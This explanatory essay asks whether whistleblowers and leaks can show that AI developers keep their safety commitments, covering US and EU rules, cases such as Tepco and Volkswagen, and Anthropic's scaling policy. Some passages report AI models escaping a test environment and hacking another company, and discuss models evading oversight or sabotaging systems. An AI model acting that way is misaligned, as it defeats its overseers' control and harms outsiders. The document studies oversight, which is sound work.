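# Whistleblowers and Leaks as Evidence of Whether AI Developers Keep Their Safety Commitments

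## Safety commitments, and who can check them

Companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, hold a model back if its risks are too great, and report what they find. Such promises are safety commitments, whether voluntary or required by law. Most of the evidence on whether a company kept its commitments is in its internal records (the documents, messages, logs and test results its staff produce at work), which outsiders rarely see.

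Insider evidence is testimony or records that reach an outsider through a whistleblower or a leak. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A leak is an unauthorised release of internal information, usually to the press and often anonymous. How much insider evidence can add depends on what the developer promised and on what regulators and hired evaluators can already see.

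### What developers have promised, and what it costs to break a promise

In July 2023, seven US companies accepted voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to internal and external red-teaming of all major public releases of new models, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities. The document sets no penalty for skipping this testing. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

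The July list applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the second-round text from September, applies to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. A developer that trails the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without red-teaming and still comply with the July wording, but the same release would break the September wording. Both lists were meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and a developer could now argue that its 2023 promises have lapsed.

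Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This is about the strongest promise a developer can make, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The promise is voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking it. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry it out, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time, complains that people paid almost no attention to what the companies' existing safety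 plans required or whether the companies followed them.

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces a hard limit from an early version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigations, and would develop further only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI assigned the scores itself. When it wrote this limit, a breach would have somewhat damaged its reputation but probably had no other consequences.

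California changed that with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general may sue. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These companies can easily afford a million dollars, so an official finding that a company broke its commitment probably does it more harm than the fine. The developer also writes the framework itself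 and may loosen it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. METR's comparison of the rules, updated in July 2026, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both, though the Illinois framework duty begins a year later.

In Europe, the concrete promises are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes one of them, that signatories will have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to doing their own testing. Signing the Code is optional, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding and which the European AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. A signatory that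 drops its external evaluators weakens its case that it complies with the act. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other adequate means.

### What official monitoring sees

In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about how little outsiders could check their employers' safety commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes the letter's statement that the companies held substantial non-public information about risks and safeguards, with "only weak obligations" to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Legislation has since made that partly out of date. There is now some official monitoring, including checks by regulators, inspectors, appointed auditors and contracted evaluators, and the reports that companies must file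 with them.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and to state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so the original should at least exist if an authority later demands it. The European AI Office gets a fuller report before a model goes on the market, including the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

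Authorities also receive incident reports. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for most incidents, and the European deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the harm. Developers must report only what the law defines as an incident, and California's definition is narrow. It covers certain events that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

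A serious event can fall outside all of that. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. When the attorney general sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, he relied on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). So a developer can face legal consequences for unsafe conduct even when the AI statute does not apply, but there may be no incident report.

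Contracted evaluators get closer to the model. Under the EU Code, they should have adequate access, which may include a version with most safeguards removed, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. But the developer hires them, and does not have to for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". They test what the developer gives them, and would not ordinarily read the messages in which managers decided what to do about a bad result.

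The biggest gap concerns models that only the developer's own staff use. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so these models need no public report, however capable they are. Yet the developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the mechanisms that oversee it. A developer can therefore break a legally binding promise about an internal model without having to publish anything that would reveal the breach. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, the developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the tests behind it. The summary is also exempt from public-records requests. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because its definition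 of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Testing the public product from outside does little to show whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Such tests miss every non-public use. A dishonest developer might recognise that it is being tested and fake the results. A model's behaviour also reveals little about its history. If a model is easy to misuse, an outsider cannot tell whether someone trained the safeguards away or whether they were never good enough.

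Illinois will come closest to having an outsider read developers' internal records. From 2028, every large developer there must hire an independent auditor each year and supply all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying. The auditor will check whether the developer followed its framework and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on 18 November that California had proposed ongoing oversight requirements for developers, but these are recommendations for legislation.

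### How an internal record gets out

Until auditors of that kind are at work, outsiders can get the records themselves in four ways: whistleblowing, leaks, compelled disclosure and voluntary publication by the company. In compelled disclosure, a company hands over records under a subpoena, a court order or a regulator's legal demand. In each of the four cases, a different person chooses what outsiders get to read.

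| Route | What tends to arrive | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | An account of a specific concern, often with some documents | The worker, from what the job lets him or her see |
| Leak | A document or a run of messages, often with little context | The leaker, and then the journalist who decides what to print |
| Compelled disclosure | A large body of records on the matters that the demand covers | The authority that words the demand, and the company's lawyers who answer it |
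| Company publication | Finished reports, summaries and accounts of incidents | The company |

Whistleblowers come forward because something looked wrong, so their material tends to focus on the problem and may leave out that someone fixed it. Their major advantage as sources is that investigators can ask them follow-up questions, which is often impossible with an anonymous leak. Statutes also forbid employers to retaliate against workers for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Retaliation means dismissal, loss of pay or other harm in return for a report, and people who leak to the press usually have less protection against it.

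Of the four, only compelled disclosure regularly produces records that nobody inside the company wanted to bring forward, as well as those that favour the company. But it is slow, and somebody must already suspect enough to know what to ask for. Whistleblowers are often most useful in providing that lead. A regulator who hears one person's account of a skipped test knows which test results to demand, and those results can then corroborate the account independently.

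Companies' statements about themselves can be useful evidence. An admission that damages the company deserves considerable weight, and in California a false statement about compliance is now itself a violation. But a company's account rarely settles who knew what beforehand. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The attorney general alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. Both sides agree that the attack happened, but they dispute what people at OpenAI knew about that environment before July. Messages and test logs from the preceding months would be far more direct evidence of this than anything the company has written since. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to disclose some of those records.

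### Insider evidence among other means of verification

Insiders are one of several possible ways to check on a developer. In a working paper that had not been through formal peer review, Baker and colleagues examine how states could verify that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance alone if fully built. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that connects the chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

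The hardware layers would be more precise, but they depend on engineering problems that nobody has fully solved. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues rate them "relatively simple, precedented, and implementation-ready". The one drawback they list is unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Nobody knows the detection rate, which is the probability that a violation comes to light within a given time. Baker and colleagues also have in mind a formal programme in which workers regularly meet the verifiers in person, which is much more than the legal protection and hotline that SB 53 provides.

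Some of what applies to treaties does not apply well to company promises. A state determined to cheat can watch and intimidate its workers in ways that a company in San Francisco cannot. The hardware layers are designed to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips. That would help check a promise not to train a certain model, but it would do little to check a promise that senior managers would review the test results before release, or that the safety team would be free to object. Of the six layers, only those that work through people can help much in checking promises about how people behave.

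Insiders will notice some breaches of safety commitments far more easily than others. Baker and colleagues think staff would be well placed to reveal whether most employees work under the security practices their company claims, since those practices affect their daily work. A violation that needs only a few people is much harder to catch, because a company can choose those people carefully and monitor them. Large-scale AI development is hard to hide because it typically involves hundreds of people, but that number could fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

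## Cases in other industries where insiders revealed what inspectors had missed

AI safety commitments are only a few years old, so there is little history to judge them by. Inspectors have checked reactors, drug factories and weapons programmes for much longer, and in several well-known cases an insider exposed something they had missed. Learning from such a case requires knowing what the company or government had claimed, what the inspectors checked, what the insider added, and what happened next.

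Some of these cases are stronger than others. For Tokyo Electric Power, Facebook and Iraq, it is fairly clear what the monitor believed before the insider evidence arrived. It is much less clear that inspectors at Ranbaxy and Theranos missed anything they could have seen. Volkswagen is a counterexample, because researchers with no inside access caught the problem first.

### Falsified reactor records at Tokyo Electric Power

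Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), Japan's largest electric utility, owned 17 nuclear reactors. It arranged many of their safety inspections itself, hired contractors such as General Electric to do some of them, and kept the records. On 3 July 2000, a General Electric engineer wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator, giving his real name and address. The Japan Times (2002), citing unnamed sources, reported that he accused Tepco of falsifying reports about cracks in a reactor shroud (the steel cylinder around the core) at the Fukushima No. 1 plant.

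The regulator asked Tepco about this the next day, and Tepco replied later that day that it could not confirm the problem. The regulator should have given this answer almost no weight, because nobody can properly search years of inspection records in a few hours. In September the regulator inspected the plant and did not find the alleged problems either. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, later reported claims that Tepco had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment in question. If Tepco did so after 4 July, the regulator's query had tipped it off.

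On 25 December, less than six months after the informant wrote his letter, the regulator told Tepco to look again. This time it enclosed documents with his signature on them, which gave his name to the company he was accusing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Japanese officials described his letter as the first since Japan had passed a law protecting outsiders who reported nuclear operators.

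The regulator stayed in touch with the engineer, who gave it a further tip. On 29 August 2002, the regulator announced that Tepco had falsified inspection reports and concealed this for many years. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article in Nuke Info Tokyo, a newsletter critical of the nuclear industry, recounts that Tepco admitted it the same day. The engineer's letter had concerned one plant, but the regulator now said that Tepco had tried to hide shroud cracks in 13 of its 17 reactors.

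Further scrutiny revealed more misconduct. *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (The Japan Times, October 2002) reported that about ten employees of Tepco and the manufacturer Hitachi had admitted manipulating tests and submitting false reports. The two companies disagreed about who had given the order. In 2003, Tepco temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted by Shorrock (2011).

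The regulator still relied on Tepco's own calculations when it maintained that the cracks posed no safety problem.

### What Facebook told its Oversight Board

Facebook's Oversight Board is a much weaker monitor than a nuclear regulator. Facebook created it to review decisions about what users may post, and it learns about the company's systems mainly by asking questions. This makes it a closer comparison for outsiders checking AI developers' voluntary commitments, who often have no legal power to demand anything.

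In early 2021, while the Oversight Board was reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, Facebook asked it for advice on how to treat political leaders' accounts. Facebook told the Board that it had never had a general rule that was more permissive for political leaders than for other users. It did not mention cross-check, a system that gave high-profile users' posts an extra internal review when they appeared to break the rules, until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. Even then, its answer matched what it had published in 2018 in response to an earlier leak.

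In May 2021 the Board asked Facebook to explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and to report how often the system made mistakes compared with ordinary moderation. Facebook claimed to be fully implementing the first request but published nothing meaningful about how it selected accounts. It refused to report error rates, saying its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" that went through cross-check. In September the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

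These two figures measure different things. Facebook later told the Board that cross-check handled fewer than 10,000 reviews a day on average, which is small for a company that makes millions of content decisions a day. The phrase was arguably true, but it was badly misleading about how many people the system covered, and Facebook conceded that it should not have used it. The Board acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large the programme was.

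The Journal also described a 2019 internal review, which found that up to 90% of reports against accounts in the system were never reviewed. If so, some influential users were in practice exempt from the rules. Facebook replied that these numbers came from an analysis of anecdotal cases that did not meet its usual standard for published figures. It also said that moderators were then reviewing 84% of the reported content. The two figures could both be correct, since they describe different years and Facebook may have measured them differently. The Board asked to see the research.

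In October 2021, the Oversight Board concluded in its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021* that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. By then Facebook had asked the Board to review the whole system and had agreed to hand over the documents behind the Journal's reporting and volunteer relevant context in future cases. Facebook later announced, in an update to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), that it would check each year which users were on its lists and whether the criteria for including them still made sense.

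Of the 156 questions the Board asked about decisions published by the end of June 2021, Facebook had answered 130 in full and 12 in part, and had declined to answer 14. A monitor can get answers to nearly all its questions and still miss the main problem if it doesn't know what to ask. The leaked documents helped mainly by showing the Board which questions it should have asked.

### Iraq's weapons, before and after Hussein Kamel

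After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq complied. Until mid-1995, Iraq claimed that its biological programme had been a small defensive research effort with ten staff. The dates do not fit well with the common account that General Hussein Kamel exposed this lie. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in August 1995.

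UNSCOM had already worked out most of the answer. In its report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (20 June 1995), it explained that Iraq had bought or tried to buy everything it needed to make biological agents, and could not show that it had used all of it legitimately. Foreign governments had supplied documents that supported this. UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the materials for weapons. According to *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, published by The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, the cover-up began to fail in early 1995, when inspectors confronted Iraq with their evidence.

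On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents, but denied ever putting them into weapons. The admission was public by 11 July, when *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995) reported that it had apparently led the Security Council to postpone considering whether to lift the oil embargo. Kamel did not leave Baghdad until 7 August.

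His departure did change what Iraq admitted. Three days before it, Iraq had submitted what it called a full, final and complete disclosure, which still denied that it had made biological weapons. On 17 August Iraq withdrew that declaration. It now admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. A second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 11 October, contains UNSCOM's account of these weeks. With Kamel gone, Iraqi officials could blame him for the concealment, and they claimed that senior leaders had known nothing about it.

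On 20 August, an Iraqi general suggested that the inspectors stop at a farm on their way to the airfield. He claimed that the farm had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, the inspectors found boxes holding well over half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned missile parts. The Iraqi government had chosen when to reveal this material and may have chosen what the collection included. Files from the headquarters of Iraq's military industries were missing, and UNSCOM doubted that it had received everything.

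UNSCOM did not interview Kamel until 22 August, five days after Iraq's new admissions. According to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, Kamel recalled that there had been "very few" biological warheads. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, suggested the number 25, and Kamel agreed. His agreement is poor corroboration because Ekeus supplied the number. Kamel was more useful when he volunteered information, such as the design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres. Iraq disclosed designs with that range at the end of September. But Kamel also denied that Iraq had flight-tested chemical warheads, though he allowed that he might have forgotten a test. Iraq later disclosed three such flights, so his knowledge was incomplete or inaccurate even though he had been in charge.

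The discoveries about missiles and chemical weapons were the most embarrassing for the inspectors, because UNSCOM had reported in June that it had essentially finished accounting for Iraq's banned missiles and had a good overall picture of the chemical programme. In October it withdrew much of that assessment. Iraq had secretly made its own missile engines, and had declared 89 missiles destroyed instead of the true number, 83, to hide this. Its work on the nerve agent VX was also much larger and more advanced than it had admitted. Iraq acknowledged this only when inspectors confronted it with documents from the farm.

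These failures happened despite frequent inspections. Since August 1994, UNSCOM had carried out more than 450 inspections at missile sites and installed over 40 cameras in 16 facilities. The cameras recorded Iraqi staff using machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using. But cameras installed in 1994 could not show what a factory had made in 1990, so inspectors depended on records and on people who had been there.

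In a follow-up report, the United Nations (1995) stated that the new information had "greatly expedited" UNSCOM's work, which would otherwise have needed many more inspections and inquiries abroad. This suggests that UNSCOM expected to resolve its existing concerns eventually, even without Kamel. That is believable for the biological programme, where it was already suspicious, but less so for the missile engines, because in June it had thought that the remaining questions about missiles were minor.

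Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and that "nothing remained". UNSCOM could not confirm this, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without supervision and nobody could tell the inspectors when. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons, so he was probably right. An insider can point inspectors to a hidden warhead, but it is much harder for anyone to prove that none are left.

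### Ranbaxy and Theranos are weaker examples

Dinesh Thakur, an executive at the Indian drug company Ranbaxy, was well placed to learn that it was giving the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) false information. According to his complaint, as summarised by the law firm Skadden (2013), he set up an office that oversaw internal data on how Ranbaxy developed and made its drugs. He worked there from June 2003 to April 2005. Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013) reports that he resolved not to give his family any more Ranbaxy drugs until he knew what was wrong, then spent months finding out. Thakur has said that he went to the authorities because management knew about the problems and failed to correct them. In April 2007 he also filed a lawsuit on the government's behalf, under a law that gives such whistleblowers a share of any money recovered.

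In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Four of them were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, and Thakur received about $49 million of it. Official monitoring had clearly failed in one respect, because the annual reports the FDA received contained false statements.

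But the Ranbaxy case does not establish that FDA inspectors missed anything when they visited the factories. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) explains that the charge of selling adulterated drugs relied on what FDA inspectors had documented in 2006 and 2008. In the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), Thakur's lawyer calls him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. This is plausible because the inspections came after Thakur had left the company, though the lawyer had an interest in saying so. If the lawyer is right, Thakur gave the inspectors valuable information about where to look, but that does not show that earlier inspectors had looked there and found nothing.

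Theranos is an even more awkward case. This US start-up, once valued at $9 billion, claimed that it could run blood tests on a few drops of blood, but it was using conventional equipment for many of them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, inspected its laboratory in Newark, California, in December 2013 and cited several problems, which Theranos said it had quickly fixed (Fortune, 2016). After another inspection, which ended on 23 December 2015, CMS warned that conditions at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy (The Scientist, *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*). Among other failures, the laboratory had reported results from an important blood-clotting test without making sure that its quality control was acceptable (KFF Health News, *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*).

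It is disputed whether Theranos showed inspectors a laboratory full of ordinary machines and hid the one that held its own devices, as in the popular version of the story. Theranos pointed out that CMS had issued no findings on that allegation. The lack of findings leaves the allegation unproven but does not refute it, since CMS may not have pursued the question.

It is also hard to tell how much an insider contributed to the second inspection. In its sanctions letter, CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so a complaint was part of the reason for it. But recertification is routine, and inspectors would probably have come at some point anyway. Conditions could have got worse in the two years between the visits. CMS eventually reduced its fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed not to own or run a clinical laboratory for two years.

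### Volkswagen, where outsiders found the problem first

Volkswagen claimed its "clean diesel" cars met US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. Regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published patterns of acceleration and braking. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised these patterns and switched the car to a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year.

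Regulators' other checks did not indicate a problem. Manufacturers tested some cars already on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its own tests on a few dozen vehicles a year.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions while driving on real roads, which the regulators had not done. They published the results in March 2014 in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. Regulators asked Volkswagen about the discrepancy, and for more than 18 months its employees offered innocent technical explanations. The company admitted the truth in September 2015. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by the California regulator CARB, credits the university study with raising the questions that led to the discovery.

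The road tests showed that emissions were too high, but they could not show whether Volkswagen had cheated, and the company blamed an engineering fault. Insiders and internal records supplied the evidence of intent. James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, pleaded guilty and admitted that he and his colleagues had planned the cheating software after realising that the engine could not satisfy both customers and the new emissions rules. Volkswagen signed its own statement of facts as part of its plea agreement, which the U.S. Department of Justice published. Prosecutors also alleged that engineers had explained the software to two managers in July 2012, and that the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it.

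Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion to settle the criminal charges and several civil claims, on top of much larger settlements over the cars. It also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and fake the results, and Baker and colleagues fear that a dishonest AI developer might do something similar. But researchers could get hold of a Volkswagen and test it on roads the manufacturer didn't control. Outsiders can't run that kind of independent test on an AI model that only the developer's own staff use.

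### What the cases have in common

In every case, the monitor relied on something that the monitored party could manipulate. Tepco kept its own inspection records, Facebook decided how to answer questions, Ranbaxy wrote its own reports to the FDA, and Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were being tested. More inspections of the same kind would not have helped much. The monitors were not necessarily careless, and UNSCOM in particular was intrusive and well staffed.

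The successful disclosures were also specific enough to check. Tepco's informant named a plant and a type of defect, and backed his claim with documents. The reports about Facebook gave a number that the Board could compare with what the company had told it. A general warning that Tepco had a bad safety culture might have been just as true, but the regulator would have found it much harder to act on.

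Specific evidence still needed someone willing and able to follow it up. Tepco's regulator had a signed letter in July 2000 and got almost nothing from it for two years, partly because it kept asking Tepco to investigate itself. The Oversight Board had no power to make Facebook hand over documents, and probably got them because the story was already in the newspapers. Insider evidence was most useful where the monitor already knew the subject well. UNSCOM could use the farm documents to challenge Iraq about VX within weeks because it had spent four years studying Iraq's chemical programme.

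The table gives the time between the first known sign of a problem inside the organisation and the official response. It leaves out Theranos because it is hard to tell whether the complaint or the routine recertification prompted the response.

| Case | First known internal warning or break | Official response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tepco | Engineer's letter, July 2000 | Regulator announces the falsification, August 2002 | Almost 26 months |
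| Facebook | Internal review of cross-check, 2019 | Oversight Board criticises Facebook, October 2021 | About two years |
| Iraq | Kamel leaves Baghdad, 7 August 1995 | Iraq gives UNSCOM a new account, 17 August 1995 | Ten days, after four years of inspections |
| Ranbaxy | Thakur investigates, about 2004 | FDA bars about 30 drugs, 2008; guilty plea, May 2013 | About four years to the ban and almost nine to the plea |
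| Volkswagen | Engineers allegedly explain the software to managers, July 2012 | Company admits the cheating to regulators, September 2015 | Just over three years |

These intervals are only roughly comparable. Facebook's 2019 review was an internal document that the Board did not see at the time, whereas the Tepco letter went straight to the regulator. Publicity made a large difference for Facebook, where the Board reached its conclusion about a month after the Journal published. Iraq moved even faster, but it was under sanctions and had just lost the man who knew its secrets, and few companies will ever be under that much pressure.

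Delays of two years or more would be a serious problem for AI. Reactors and car engines stay in use for a long time, so a late finding can still prevent harm. An AI developer would probably have replaced the model before a two-year inquiry finished. The finding could still help people judge whether the company had kept its commitment and whether to trust its next one, but it would come too late to stop the release.

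The violations in these cases were also unusually easy to expose because they were large and went on for years. Tepco concealed its false records for more than a decade, and prosecutors described Volkswagen's scheme as a conspiracy of nearly ten years. Such schemes leave many records. But if three managers at an AI developer decide one afternoon to release a model before its last safety test has finished, there may be only a few messages about it, and perhaps nobody else will realise that a commitment applied.

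### How far famous cases mislead

These cases are well known because the truth came out. A collection of cases in which an insider exposed a violation will contain only successes, even if 99 of every 100 disclosures achieve nothing. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how likely a disclosure is to work, or how likely anyone is to make one.

The Tepco case could easily have been missing from this collection. If the engineer had given up after the inspection of September 2000, the files would contain an allegation that the regulator had investigated and could not confirm, which would look just like a false alarm. The informant may have been right in many such files and was certainly wrong in some, but it is very hard for outsiders to tell which.

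Insider evidence also failed in some of the famous cases. The Tepco scandal of 2002 was exposed thoroughly, with a regulator's inquiry, public admissions and idled reactors, yet it emerged only in 2006 that somebody had falsified cooling-water data at two Tepco plants in the 1980s. At Volkswagen, engineers had been planning the cheating software since about 2006 and a number of people knew exactly what was happening, but it took a university study in 2014 to alert the regulators.

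Retelling also biases these cases toward insiders, because a defector makes a better story than analysts counting missing laboratory supplies. The popular account of Iraq credits Kamel with some things that UNSCOM had already worked out, and popular accounts of Theranos and Ranbaxy are probably simplified in similar ways. Anyone who learns from these accounts will overrate insiders and underrate inspectors, whose suspicions often made the insiders' information useful.

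The famous cases are better evidence of how official monitoring fails than of how often insiders make up for it. A single well-documented case is enough to show that hundreds of inspections can miss a major violation, or that a company can answer most of a monitor's questions and still mislead it. So a clean inspection report should carry little weight if the company chose what the inspectors saw. Estimating how often insiders reveal what inspectors miss would require a sample of violations chosen without regard to how they came to light, and even that sample would leave out undiscovered violations.

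## Turning a commitment into claims that internal records can test

A leaked document can show that a company broke a promise only if the promise is specific enough for a document to contradict. Anyone checking a safety commitment should start by rewriting it as a claim with four parts: who had to act, what they had to do, by when, and what threshold triggered the duty. Safety frameworks rarely state commitments this way. They mix firm promises with aims and descriptions of current practice, so the checker has to write part of the claim.

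### A promise about models that only staff use

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, took effect on 8 July 2026. It says that if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis of the new model within 30 days. This promise covers the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them, and the risk that models might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

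The act and the time are clear, since Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days. The actor is less clear, because this passage doesn't specify who makes the determination. Elsewhere in the policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, and the officer and the CEO together approve the company's regular Risk Reports. A checker could reasonably treat a conclusion by either of them as Anthropic's.

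The threshold is the weakest part of the promise because the 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff start using the model or the day a test gives a worrying result. A company could comply with the letter of the promise by never making a determination. Anthropic narrows this gap in its rules for Risk Reports, where the significantly riskier internal models include, at a minimum, any that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The two rules are worded so similarly that Anthropic would struggle to argue that such a model fell outside the 30-day promise, unless it had already published an analysis of an equally risky model.

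The promise then becomes a claim that can be checked against records: if Anthropic's CEO or Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that model M, then in internal use, posed significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model the company had publicly analysed, Anthropic published an analysis of M within 30 days of that conclusion. To show a breach, a checker would have to establish four things.

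| What the checker must establish | Records that would confirm or refute it | Who would probably hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff were using M by a certain date | Deployment logs, access permissions, records of computing time | Infrastructure engineers, researchers who used M |
| M posed significantly greater risks than models already analysed in public | Evaluation logs, draft risk assessments, Anthropic's earlier public reports | Evaluation and alignment researchers |
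| The CEO or the officer had concluded this by a certain date | Approval minutes, signed decisions, messages, briefing papers | The two of them, and the staff who prepared their papers |
| Anthropic published no analysis in the next 30 days | Its website and archived copies of it | Anyone |

Suppose the deployment logs show that researchers began using M for large-scale autonomous research on 1 September. The officer signs a determination on 20 October, and Anthropic publishes its analysis on 10 November, 21 days later. On these records, Anthropic kept its promise. Then someone leaks a message from 8 September in which the officer tells the evaluation team that M is clearly riskier than anything Anthropic has written about. If the count starts from that message, Anthropic took 63 days to publish.

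Anthropic would probably reply that only a formal decision counts as a determination. A regulator could answer that this reading lets the company postpone its own deadline indefinitely. Without the message, nobody outside the company would know there was a dispute to resolve, though the message doesn't resolve it.

The evaluation log would be much weaker evidence on its own. A high score on 5 September shows what managers could have concluded, but they may not have seen it or may have had good reason to think the test was faulty. The checker should also look for records that would clear the company, such as an earlier public report on a model with the same abilities.

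### Promises too vague to break

In the same policy, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. Either three evaluations or three hundred might count as significant effort. If an insider showed that the evaluation team was small and rushed, that would be worth knowing, but only a complete failure to investigate would clearly break the promise.

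Other promises are testable but easy to misread. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep following that description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It can therefore switch a safeguard off without breaking the promise. A leaked message showing that it did so in March would reveal a breach only if the change was noteworthy and Anthropic then failed to report it. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so the checker might have to wait until September to find out.

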